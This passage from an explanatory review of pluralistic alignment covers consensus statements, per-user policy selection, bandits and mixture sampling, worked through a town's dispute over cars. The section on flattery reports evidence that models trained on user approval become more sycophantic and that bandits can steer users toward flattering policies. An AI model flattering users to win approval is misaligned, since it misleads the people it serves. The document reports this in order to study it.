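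The members' own positions tended to move the other way, with the majority growing in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. The weights are also averages over many groups, and they are based on a rough measure. An opinion's place on the line had a correlation of only 0.64 with its writer's own rating. A particular statement may still leave out what its minority cares about most.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements caused the shifts.

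### A rule that gives minorities a veto

The Habermas Machine combines rankings with the Schulze method, which picks the statement that beats every rival head-to-head. If no statement does, Schulze compares chains of victories, whereas another method, maximal lotteries, picks at random. Tessler and colleagues chose Schulze because near-identical drafts don't split the vote. But Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that Schulze lets a slim majority override everyone else. For example, it would pick the ban in the divided town.

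They instead define common ground with the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The idea is that a group's power to block a statement should grow with its size. A group can block a statement if there is a set of other statements that every member prefers to it, and

share of all statements in the set > 1 − (group's share of the population) + ε

A statement is in the ε-proportional veto core if no group can block it. A larger ε makes blocking harder. A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which no group can block it, so lower is better and zero is best.

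In the divided town, 45% of people rank the ban last, so they prefer two-thirds of the answers to it. With ε at zero, they can block the ban because two-thirds is more than 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The other 55% can block "open" in the same way, which leaves only "hours" in the core. In the original town, the 20% who want open roads also rank the ban last, but they can't block it because two-thirds is less than 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. "Ban" and "hours" are both in the core, so the developer needs a second rule to choose between them.

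A group's power to block a statement also depends on what the model drafts. If it writes ten statements for the original town, and the motorists prefer nine of them to the ban, their set contains 90% of the statements and they can block the ban after all. The developer who sets up the drafting therefore influences which groups have a veto. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge this and say voters need to find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable.

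Their algorithm for finding a statement in the core is simple:

1. Have the model draft a large number of statements.
2. Pick a person at random, ask which remaining statement they like least, and delete it.
3. Repeat step 2 until one statement is left.

With only the town's three answers, the algorithm would return "hours" 60% of the time, "ban" 36% and "open" 4%. "Open" survives when both random picks are people who want open roads. A longer list and more people reduce the role of chance. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof requires about 10,800 drafts and nearly as many deletions, regardless of population size. The researchers also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can succeed with far fewer as ε shrinks.

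Identifying a consensus statement is harder than generating one. Thirty random drafts are enough for a 95% chance that at least one is in the core at ε = 0.1, but nobody would know which. No resident could read 10,800 drafts, so in practice a developer would accept a weaker guarantee or use a model to predict people's choices.

### Voting rules and models asked to choose

Chooi and colleagues then compared voting rules with language models on six American political topics. For each trial, GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, played 100 people with detailed personal profiles. It wrote a statement for each person and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Every method in the table had to pick one of 20 statements, and the voting rules used the rankings of 20 people. The researchers then calculated the winner's critical ε using all 100 people and all 100 statements.

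| Method | Critical ε on abortion | Average over six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Points for each rank (Borda count) | 0.0075 | 0.0026 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0047 |
| Model asked to choose | 0.0038 | 0.0073 |
| Model asked to choose, with the rankings | 0.0143 | 0.0148 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0180 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0337 |

The veto rule was bound to do well because it selects for exactly what critical ε measures, so the other results in the table are more informative. Counting first choices did worse than picking at random. A model simply asked for the best consensus statement did fairly well, but on average it did worse than the Schulze method, and giving it everyone's rankings made its choices worse.

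The researchers also asked models to write a new statement instead of choosing one. When the models were given the rankings, their statements had an average critical ε of 0.0054, close to the Schulze method's. The results were much worse when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, the model's statements for these voters had a critical ε of 0.198, compared with 0.175 for a random statement and 0.0013 for the veto rule. The model seems to have written for an imagined general public. A town whose residents differ from that public would be better off with an explicit rule.

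One model played all the voters, so these results may not apply to people. It was also instructed to make every statement a "bridging" one, which probably explains why even random statements often did well. However, the voting rules had the same order from best to worst on real rankings, including some from the Habermas Machine experiments.

### Discussing, being represented or leaving it to one AI

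People may care about how a system reaches its result as well as about the result itself. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to try three processes in random order. The output each time was a budget divided among four priorities for AI safety, rather than a written statement. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. The processes were:

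- Direct discussion. The participant joined a discussion with four AI agents, each of which played an invented person. Another AI, the "Policy Writer", drafted the budget.
- Pluralistic agents. An AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the discussion.
- Single AI. The Policy Writer interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four mock interviews with invented people. There was no discussion.

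Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI. The pluralistic agents thus closed just over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on this scale, and 68% of it on a separate satisfaction questionnaire. Participants rated direct discussion and pluralistic agents about equally fair, and both fairer than the single AI.

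"Direct discussion" here means one human among AI agents, so the study did not test discussion between people. Participants were evenly split when asked whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans. The ratings also can't separate how much people liked taking part from how much they liked the budget.

An assistant that distils the answers of policies A, B and C is closest to the single AI, and it may not interview the user at all. If the pattern holds for written statements, residents would probably be less satisfied with its text than with one they helped write.

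The team also ran 5,947 discussions between agents that represented simulated people. Agents had more influence on the budget if they spoke later, or if they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. The same could happen between policies. If policy A gives longer answers than policy C, the drafts may lean towards a ban for that reason alone, so the developer should at least give every policy the same length limit.

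### How disagreement disappears

Once the system has picked a statement, everyone who asks gets the same text, whereas two residents have a 63.5% chance of receiving different recommendations under mixture sampling. Each resident also sees only one proposal, even if the text mentions some of the reasons for the others. Halpern and colleagues classify consensus statements as a form of Overton pluralism, but a text that recommends only limited hours doesn't meet the original definition of that term, which requires every reasonable answer to appear.

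An example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random shows how a consensus statement can leave out what most participants wanted. Three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits, to reduce pollution and deaths. Another thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 miles per hour in built-up areas, reduced. The third was mostly happy with the current limits. The system's statement began with the claim that "speed limits are currently appropriate", then recommended stricter enforcement and teaching people how speed affects fuel use and pollution. It kept some of the first person's reasons but gave no sign that two of the three wanted at least some limits lowered.

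The members of a discussion group know that they disagreed, because each wrote an opinion. But someone who asks an assistant about the town centre sees only the final text and may conclude that nobody wants a full ban or open roads.

### Criticisms and replies

The easiest way to win everyone's approval is to be vague. Few residents would object to "the town should balance access and clean air", but the council couldn't use it to decide what to do. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a largely sympathetic essay on the Habermas Machine, warns that using the method with very large groups could produce short, bland statements. The groups in the experiments were small, and outside readers found the statements informative.

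As a remedy, the essay proposes working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. Residents could check the text at each stage. Nobody has shown that this works, and each merger could lose more detail.

Anthis and colleagues ran into a related problem in an earlier experiment, where agents wrote policy statements for simulated people. The agents agreed so quickly that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the text. The researchers switched to budgets because money for one priority has to come from another. The town's developer could similarly require every draft to give exact hours, list the exemptions and state who would pay.

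*Pressure towards agreement.* Some critics doubt that agreement is a good goal. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view, and that people who still disagree may endorse it because the process was fair. According to the essay, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. People can be influenced without feeling pressure, though, and positions did move towards the majority more often than away from it. The researchers found no link between this shift and the number of statements a group saw on the majority's side.

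The reply is weaker for an assistant, because a user who takes no part in the process has no fair procedure to endorse and cannot criticise the draft. Bakker and colleagues themselves warn that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous, or use it to justify actions it doesn't support.

A draft can win because a reward model predicts that people would accept it, even if they wouldn't. The essay concedes that no model will predict preferences perfectly, and that errors may mostly affect people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. It suggests letting participants see and correct the predictions about them. In the Habermas Machine experiments, predictions only narrowed down the drafts, and the members voted on the finalists.

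*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that relies more on people. They used it to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Members of the public first vote on each other's suggestions, and software estimates most of the votes because nobody can read every suggestion. The process favours suggestions that have high support even in the least supportive demographic group. GPT-4 turns these into draft clauses, which experts and a second public group help refine. A large representative sample then votes on the finished text.

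Each run took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 Americans. Between 75% and 81% supported the final guidelines, with at least 70% support in every demographic group. Measuring people's support this way gives much better evidence than predicting it. However, a rule based on demographic groups protects a minority only if its members share a demographic trait. If the town's supporters of open roads were spread evenly across ages, incomes and parties, a policy that all of them opposed could still have 80% support in every group.

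An assistant can't hold a vote on every question, but for questions that many people ask, the developer could show the consensus statement to a sample of residents before using it and compare their ratings with the predicted ones.

*Loss of human contact.* *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the Communications of the ACM blog, objects that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democracy. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who deal only with a mediator miss body language and the chance to form relationships. They think their system's main advantage is that it makes deliberation quick, fair and possible on a large scale.

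### Endorsing a statement and describing a disagreement

People can approve of a text because they support what it proposes or because they think it describes the dispute correctly. Bakker and colleagues separate consensus statements from summaries on this basis. A summary should be accurate, while a consensus statement needs the agreement of the people it speaks for. For example, "Admit cars until ten in the morning" is a proposal, which can be tested by asking residents whether they support it. "45% most want a ban, 35% limited hours and 20% open roads" is a summary, which all the residents could accept as accurate while still disagreeing about the cars.

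Research on group statements often uses "common ground" for two kinds of text. The essay on the Habermas Machine, for example, applies it to statements of shared values and to texts of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". A high approval rating is therefore hard to interpret, because it could mean that people support the proposal or that they recognise the dispute as described. A developer should ask separately whether people support the proposal and whether the text describes the dispute accurately.

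An assistant can also give a consensus answer and describe the disagreement behind it. Konya and colleagues accompany each policy with a "citizens' statement", which lists the reasons for and against it that the most participants agreed with. For the town, the assistant could propose limited hours, then say that 55% of residents prefer this to a full ban, 45% prefer the ban, and a fifth want no restrictions at all, and give each group's main reason.

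## Selecting one policy for each user

Per-user selection gives each resident one of the town's answers instead of merging them into a consensus statement. Halpern and colleagues suggest it for personal assistants, text in a company's house style, and safety rules that differ between groups.

Most research on personalisation instead adapts one model to each individual. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, compare this to having a suit made, and choosing from existing models to buying one off the rack. They note the two approaches share many benefits and risks, so evidence on adapted models is useful here too.

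### Matching a user to a policy

The system collects information about the user, scores each policy against it, and answers with the best match. There are four main ways to do this:

| Method | What the system knows | When the match changes | What a new user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared preference | What the user says they want | When the user edits it | A default answer |
| Choice from a menu | Which policy the user picked | When the user picks again | The menu |
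| Inference from past ratings | Which answers the user preferred before | After new ratings | A default, then a rough guess |
| Bandit | How the user responded to each policy | After every answer | A trial of each policy |

Declared preferences can last for at least two years. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 people from 52 countries who had described two years earlier how they wanted AI to behave. When shown their old descriptions, 92% agreed that they still applied. Almost half made edits, but these were small on average. But the descriptions covered general wishes, and a resident's opinion on a specific question like the ban could change after one week of a trial closure.

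A bigger problem is that residents can declare a position such as "I want open roads" only if they already have an answer. The system could ask about priorities instead, such as clean air or easy access, but it would then have to guess which answer follows from them. A menu works better for undecided residents, although a menu that shows the full answers is really a slate.

The default policy for new users also matters. If the town's assistant gives them "ban", 45% get their first choice and 20% get their last. If it gives them "hours", only 35% get their first choice, but nobody gets their last.

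### What happens when the match is wrong

If every declaration is right, every resident gets their preferred answer. Suppose the system guesses wrongly for three residents in ten, and each wrong guess is equally likely to be either of the other two policies. First, second and third choices earn 3, 2 and 1 points, as before.

| Per 100 residents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Average points |
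|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every match right | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Three in ten wrong | 70 | 15 | 15 | 2.55 |
| "Hours" for everyone | 35 | 65 | 0 | 2.35 |

Selection still has a higher average than giving everyone "hours", and would keep that advantage until about 43% of the guesses were wrong. But it gives 15 residents their least favourite answer, so a developer who cares most about the worst-off residents might prefer limited hours for everyone.

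The smallest group's answer is also the one most often sent to the wrong people. With these errors, about 26 residents in 100 read "open", and 12 of them wanted a different answer, compared with only about eight of the 40 or so who read "ban".

Each resident sees one view, so a single reply contains no diversity. Two residents have a 63.5% chance of getting different answers if every match is right, and about a 66% chance if three in ten are wrong. A developer therefore can't use the variety of answers to check whether the matching works.

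### Inferring a match from past choices

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assigns each person to the cluster whose reward model makes their past choices most likely, much as *MaxMin-RLHF* does.

Suppose that residents choose the answer their group's reward model ranks higher 80% of the time. A new resident prefers hours to ban, and then prefers open to ban:

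| Probability of the choice | Policy A's group | Policy B's group | Policy C's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| hours over ban | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| open over ban | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| both choices | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

After one comparison, B and C are tied, and the developer could break the tie with the policies' weights, which favour B. After two comparisons, C is the clear match. But a system that asks such direct questions could just ask the resident which answer they want. Inference saves effort only if choices on other subjects, such as parking charges, predict opinions about the town centre. Halpern and colleagues doubt that they do.

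Using more clusters fits people more closely but leaves less data for each reward model. Park and colleagues prove an error bound for clustering that includes a term for the differences between people in the same cluster, and collecting more ratings from each person does not remove that term.

Their other method gives every person a reward model of their own, built from shared parts:

r(answer) = θ₁f₁(answer) + … + θₖfₖ(answer)

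All users share the features f, but each user has their own k weights θ. The system learns the features from all users' comparisons, so it has to estimate only the weights for a new user. Park and colleagues measure how much worse the resulting policy is than the best one for that user. Once the features are well known, this shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to √(k/n), where n is the number of comparisons from the new user, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. In the worst case, no method can reduce it faster.

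The guarantee requires earlier users to have sufficiently different preferences. If none of them cared about access for disabled people, the system would learn little from their choices about how answers differ on it, and would choose poor answers for a new user who did care. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient for the fastest learning. The users' weights must together cover every feature that could change which answer is best. If they do, the total loss from poor recommendations stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, even if it always acts on its current best estimate. Otherwise, the loss keeps growing at least logarithmically.

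These results assume that the formula describes people's preferences correctly, and Kang also assumes that each user's best answer is clearly better than the rest. The results show how fast errors shrink, but not how many ratings a developer should collect.

The type of question raters are asked also matters. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot show how liking one answer correlates with liking another, while choices of the best of three can. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that when raters have to pick one of two answers, a split vote may come from lasting differences between people or from raters who had no real preference. A personal model can't learn anything useful from votes cast without a real preference.

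### Learning from use with a bandit

A bandit is an algorithm that learns which option works best by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler can exploit the machine that has paid best so far or explore the others in case one is better. A common rule adds a bonus to options with few trials and picks the highest total. In a simple version,

score = share of answers the user liked + 1/√(times used)

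Suppose a resident has rated 24 answers to questions about transport:

| Policy | Times used | Share liked | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| B | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Policy A has the best record, but the system tries B next because four answers are weak evidence. If the resident dislikes B's answer, B's score falls to about 0.85 and the system returns to A. If the resident likes it, B's score rises to about 1.05 and the system uses B again. A contextual bandit also takes the question as input, so it could learn to use A for questions about air quality and B for questions about shops.

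*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, called Modiste, which was tested on 80 people. Modiste chose a form of help for each task, rather than a policy with a particular viewpoint. The best version found the most similar earlier tasks and averaged the person's errors on them under each form of help. It then used those averages, with an exploration bonus, to choose the next form of help.

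In one experiment, 30 people identified animals in 100 images, either alone, with a model's prediction or with the labels other people had given. The researchers had spoiled some images so that different kinds of help worked for different animals. By the last ten images, people using the best version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors than those who always got the same help. They also did better than people who got the help chosen by a majority of the policies learned for ten earlier users. However, only five people used each version.

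In the other experiment, 50 people answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and foreign policy, with or without answers from a language model. Personalisation is worthwhile only when people's needs differ, and most people here did better with the model, so Modiste performed about as well as always showing the model's answers. It did learn to withhold them from some people who were good at mathematics.

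Modiste could learn within 60 to 100 tasks because each had a correct answer, which the system used to measure errors. The question of whether cars belong in the town centre has no correct answer, so a bandit would have to rely on the resident's approval or behaviour. Behaviour does not reliably show what people prefer. In the PRISM-X experiment, where people used four models side by side, signals such as which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote matched their stated favourite in only 30–39% of cases.

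### How much personal models gain

PRISM-X is also one of the few tests of personalised models on the people they were made for. It builds on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated models' replies. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned one model on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also learned a separate representation of each person. They compared both with Llama models, one ordinary and others given a description of the user in the prompt. Participants didn't know which model was which.

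| Model | Share of first choices after one reply | Rating after a conversation, compared with ordinary Llama (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Llama with a user description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people, and tailoring the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points. The gains from fine-tuning did not depend on the subject, even though some conversations were about controversial topics. The descriptions made results worse, largely because the models that used them wrote shorter replies.

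Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that personalizing a reward model did not reliably improve its predictions of people's choices. Their model combines weights shared by everyone with an adjustment for each person. On Community Alignment, the dataset of varied answers described earlier, removing all the adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The adjustments helped no more for people with at least 200 comparisons. For new users, adjustments based on 5 to 50 comparisons never predicted choices better than the shared weights alone, and those based on five reduced accuracy by 1.2 points.

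The method does work when strong personal preferences exist. On artificial data in which users had opposing tastes, personal weights reached 91% accuracy, compared with 52% for a single shared set. Real preferences may be weaker, or may depend on features that this reward model doesn't represent. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found wide disagreement in the survey behind Community Alignment, so the null result suggests that past choices don't easily predict who wants which answer, not that everyone wants the same answers.

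Eldagla and colleagues also found a flaw in the public code for LoRe, a well-known personalised reward model. The code formatted rejected answers with brackets and quotation marks but not the preferred ones, so a model could identify the preferred answer from punctuation alone. After they corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, roughly the same as a reward model with no personalisation.

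Two other studies show how hard it is to judge what an individual will like. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the predictions of trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised replies. Trained human raters agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how well any model could do.

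It is still unclear how much data a system needs. *PAL* needed only ten comparisons per new user, but it was tested on artificial preferences. People in PRISM averaged about 20 comparisons each, according to *EXACT* (2026). Larger personal records exist for very few people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used 40 raters of Reddit summaries, with about 3,750 comparisons each. A system can learn more from each question by asking about the pair of answers that would most reduce its uncertainty, as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) does. The paper also warns that, for some users, personalisation of any kind may not beat the standard reply.

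Simulated users are also an unreliable way to test matching. When GPT-4o played the PRISM-X participants and read their actual conversations, it identified their favourite of the four models 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time, so assuming three wrong guesses in ten for the town is not pessimistic.

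None of these experiments tested a choice between a few policies that recommend different things. Such a choice could bring larger gains, because a supporter of the ban and a supporter of open roads want different conclusions. These are also the preferences people can most easily state themselves.

### Flattery, stereotypes and echo chambers

A system that learns from users' approval may learn to flatter them. In PRISM-X, an automated judge rated the two fine-tuned models half a point more sycophantic than the others on a ten-point scale. Among replies of the same length that were alike in the other traits measured, participants rated replies about 2.3 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy. Pooled training can therefore cause flattery, but a bandit can add to it, because it would move users towards whichever policy flatters them most. A declared preference avoids this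 second problem, since the system doesn't use approval to choose the policy.

A system with little data on a user may guess their preferences from stereotypes about their age, job or location. This worked badly in PRISM-X. Models that received only demographic details had an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for models that also had a summary of the user's preferences and past conversations, and 65 for models fine-tuned for the individual user.

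In the town, suppose half the residents drive, including all 20 in every 100 who want open roads. A system that gives every driver policy C recommends open roads to half the town and is wrong for 30 residents in 100, even if it matches everyone else correctly. The error rate is the same as before, but all 30 now get their last choice, because supporters of the ban and of limited hours both rank "open" third. The average falls to 2.40 points, barely above the 2.35 from giving everyone "hours".

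*Echo chambers.* *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an early analysis of these risks, describes how a narrow choice can reinforce itself because people can rate only the answers they see. A resident who always gets policy A never gives the system a reason to try C. A bandit partly prevents this by exploring other policies. The paper also cites social media research which found that people who mostly saw opinions like their own overestimated how popular those opinions were.

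Much of this argument relies on analogies with social media and recommendation systems, and it doesn't show that a personalised assistant polarises its users. The evidence that answers become narrower is more direct, since models cover fewer opposing views when a prompt reveals what the user believes. Per-user selection narrows answers further by design, because it leaves out the other policies' answers altogether.

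### Keeping personalisation within bounds

Halpern and colleagues' argument that a small ensemble limits these risks draws on *Personalisation within bounds*, which proposes three levels of control:

1. The model's provider blocks content that is very likely to be illegal, and nobody can remove these restrictions.
2. The provider, or the company that builds the application, adds its own restrictions and requirements.
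3. Users choose freely within what remains.

The town's menu of three policies belongs to the second level. It prevents a resident from getting an assistant that grows more extreme with every conversation. The developer can also inspect all three policies in advance, which would be impossible with a separate model for every resident. Neighbours who choose the same policy see the same case for it, so they can discuss and check that case together.

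A small menu of policies limits how extreme or personalized the answers can become, but it doesn't make any single answer less one-sided. A resident who always gets policy A reads the case for a ban every time, however many policies the menu has. Halpern and colleagues did not test whether a small menu reduces echo chambers.

A requirement at the second level could help with that. *Personalisation within bounds* gives the example of requiring a personalised model to present several viewpoints on contentious topics. The town's developer could make every policy mention the other two answers and link to them. Residents would still get the recommendation they asked for and would know that others exist.

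Someone also has to set bounds on which policies users can get, and Kirk and colleagues expect these to differ between companies, with some allowing a wide range of political positions and others only centrist ones. A company that offered only "ban" and "hours" would exclude a fifth of the town, even if it matched everyone else correctly.

### Privacy and control

Personalisation requires personal data, and even a simple label such as "policy C" records a user's opinion on a political dispute. Inferring that opinion is more intrusive, because the system may store a conclusion that the user never stated. Kirk and colleagues argue that learning from indirect signals increases the risk of profiling, while learning from explicit ratings does more to reinforce existing preferences.

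People seem to prefer methods they control. PRISM-X participants rated six kinds of personalisation on how useful and comfortable they found them and how much autonomy each left them. Methods based on explicit input averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences. Participants found stated preferences and ratings of replies the most acceptable, and inferences from psychological traits or physical responses the least. Chat history came in between. Participants found it useful but thought it left them less control.

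A small menu makes control easier because the system needs to store only the name of the chosen policy, which a user can read, change or delete. It could also store the choice for just one conversation. A personal reward model is much harder to show to its user. In the one that Eldagla and colleagues built, many different sets of weights and features produce the same predictions, so an individual weight has no fixed meaning. Deleting a user's data may not be enough if the developer has already used it to train a shared model. *Personalisation within bounds* says it is unclear how users could enforce a legal right to be forgotten then.

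Users can correct a wrong match only if they know that the system matched them to a policy. Above its answer, the town's assistant could write "This is the case for open roads, which you chose in March" and offer buttons to switch policy or turn selection off. If the assistant inferred the choice instead, it should say so and name the evidence, such as earlier questions about parking, so that a driver who wants the ban can correct it.

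## Sampling an answer from the mixture

Per-user selection depends on knowing something about the user. Mixture sampling needs no such knowledge, because a random number picks the policy:

1. Ordinary software generates a random number between 0 and 1.
2. It picks policy A if the number is below 0.45, policy B if it is between 0.45 and 0.80, and policy C otherwise.
3. It sends the resident's question to that policy and returns the answer.

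A draw of 0.62, for example, picks policy B, and the resident reads "hours". In general, if policy j has weight wⱼ, the system returns answer y to prompt x with probability

π(y | x) = Σ wⱼ πⱼ(y | x)

Over many requests, each policy answers a share of them roughly equal to its weight, so if the weights match the residents' first choices, the answers will too. Halpern and colleagues consider this form especially valuable for recommendations and for creative work such as writing stories or generating images, where every result must be safe but the results should vary.

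### How long a draw lasts

The developer can draw a policy once per request, once per conversation or once per user. Each policy's average share across the town is the same in all three cases, but a single resident's experience differs greatly among them.

Drawing a new policy for every request suits unrelated creative tasks but works badly for advice. If the software drew for every message, three replies in one conversation would all come from the same policy only 14% of the time (0.45³ + 0.35³ + 0.20³). A resident who had just read the case for a ban might ask how deliveries would work and get a reply that assumes the roads are open.

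Drawing once per conversation avoids this, but the resident can still get a different recommendation the next day. Anyone who dislikes an answer can also keep starting new conversations until they get the one they want, which takes five attempts on average for "open".

Drawing once per user keeps each user's answers consistent. This amounts to per-user selection with random assignment instead of matching. The stored label is less sensitive than a matched one because it contains no information about the user's opinion.

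### How much variety sampling produces

Entropy is a standard measure of variety. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each answer. It is zero if everyone gets the same answer and 1.58 bits if three answers are equally common. The town's shares of 45%, 35% and 20% give 1.51 bits, close to the maximum for three answers.

Entropy can come from two places. Each policy may vary its own answers, and the policies may differ from one another. The total is the sum of the two:

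total entropy = average entropy within each policy + information that an answer gives about which policy wrote it

Here are three ensembles with the same weights and nearly the same total:

| Policies | Total (bits) | Average within each policy | Information about the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each always gives its first choice | 1.51 | 0 | 1.51 |
| Each gives its first choice 80% of the time and each other answer 10% | 1.55 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
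| All three give "ban" 45%, "hours" 35% and "open" 20% of the time | 1.51 | 1.51 | 0 |

The last ensemble is three copies of one policy, so the developer could delete two of them and lose nothing. A developer who measured only the total would not notice the duplication. The software should also group replies by what they recommend before measuring, because almost every reply is worded differently.

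Five residents would receive an average of 3 − (0.55⁵ + 0.65⁵ + 0.80⁵), or about 2.5, distinct recommendations. There is a 53% chance that the five see all three answers between them, and a 33% chance that none of them sees "open".

Two residents get the same answer with probability 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20², which is 36.5%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures diversity by this probability. Its inverse, 2.74 here, is the number of equally common answers that would give the same probability. The measure doesn't depend on which answer has which share, so a system that recommended open roads 45% of the time and a ban 20% would score the same.

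The chance that a resident gets their own first choice is also 36.5%, because the residents' first choices have the same shares as the draws. With 3, 2 and 1 points for a first, second and third choice, sampling compares with fixed answers as follows:

| Per 100 residents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture sampling | 36.5 | 38.5 | 25 | 2.12 |
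| "Ban" for everyone | 45 | 35 | 20 | 2.25 |
| "Hours" for everyone | 35 | 65 | 0 | 2.35 |

By this measure, residents would do better if the assistant recommended a ban to all of them. Sampling keeps every view in circulation in the town, but it gives individual residents a worse match.

### Sampling policies and blending them

Instead of drawing one policy, a developer can combine several into a single new policy. The result depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose two policies with equal weights give these probabilities:

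| | ban | hours | open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Second policy | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Mixture sampling gives each answer the average of its probabilities under the two policies. To use the geometric mean instead, the developer multiplies the two probabilities of each answer, takes the square root and rescales. An answer then loses most of its probability if even one policy almost never gives it. Limited hours therefore gets more than half of the probability, although neither policy gives that answer more than 19% of the time.

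Wang and colleagues' method, MPO, blends the policies with a geometric mean of this kind, using adjustable weights. They prove that the blend is the best policy for the weighted average of the separate rewards, under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the developer gets the result of training on the combined rewards without further reinforcement learning. In a second version, an algorithm chooses the weights to protect whichever reward does worst. In the example above, it would choose equal weights because the two policies mirror each other.

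The blend may be a sensible compromise, but it doesn't show residents the range of views. It also fails for policies A, B and C as they stand, because each always gives its first choice. Every answer therefore has zero probability under at least one policy, which makes the product zero.

Optimising the average reward doesn't always favour the middle answer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups of people who read summaries:

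| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The policy with the best average reward favours short and long summaries. But a policy trained on everyone's pairwise comparisons favours medium ones, because they win about 50.3% of comparisons with either the short or the long ones, and the comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer a summary. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". The training method can therefore lead a single policy to give a middling answer even when hardly anyone likes it much.

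### Proportional shares and majority rule

Mixture sampling corresponds to an old rule in voting theory called random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends another rule that involves chance, the maximal lottery. Suppose two players each secretly name an answer, and the player whose answer more voters prefer wins points equal to the margin in percentage points. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for naming each answer that ensures a player never loses on average, whatever the opponent does.

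In the town, the best strategy is to name "hours" every time, since it wins 10 points against "ban" and 60 against "open". The maximal lottery therefore recommends limited hours to everybody. It mixes answers only when none beats all the others. Suppose a third of residents ranked the answers ban, hours, open, another third hours, open, ban, and the rest open, ban, hours. Each answer would then beat one rival and lose to the other, both by two to one, so the lottery would give each a probability of one third.

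Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries because ordinary RLHF can go against a majority's preference. In their example, three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Across everyone's pairwise comparisons, red wins seven and blue wins six, so RLHF favours red, although most of the group prefers blue to either alternative. The paper proves that a family of methods called Nash learning from human feedback approximates maximal lotteries. These methods train a policy to be preferred at least half the time against any rival policy.

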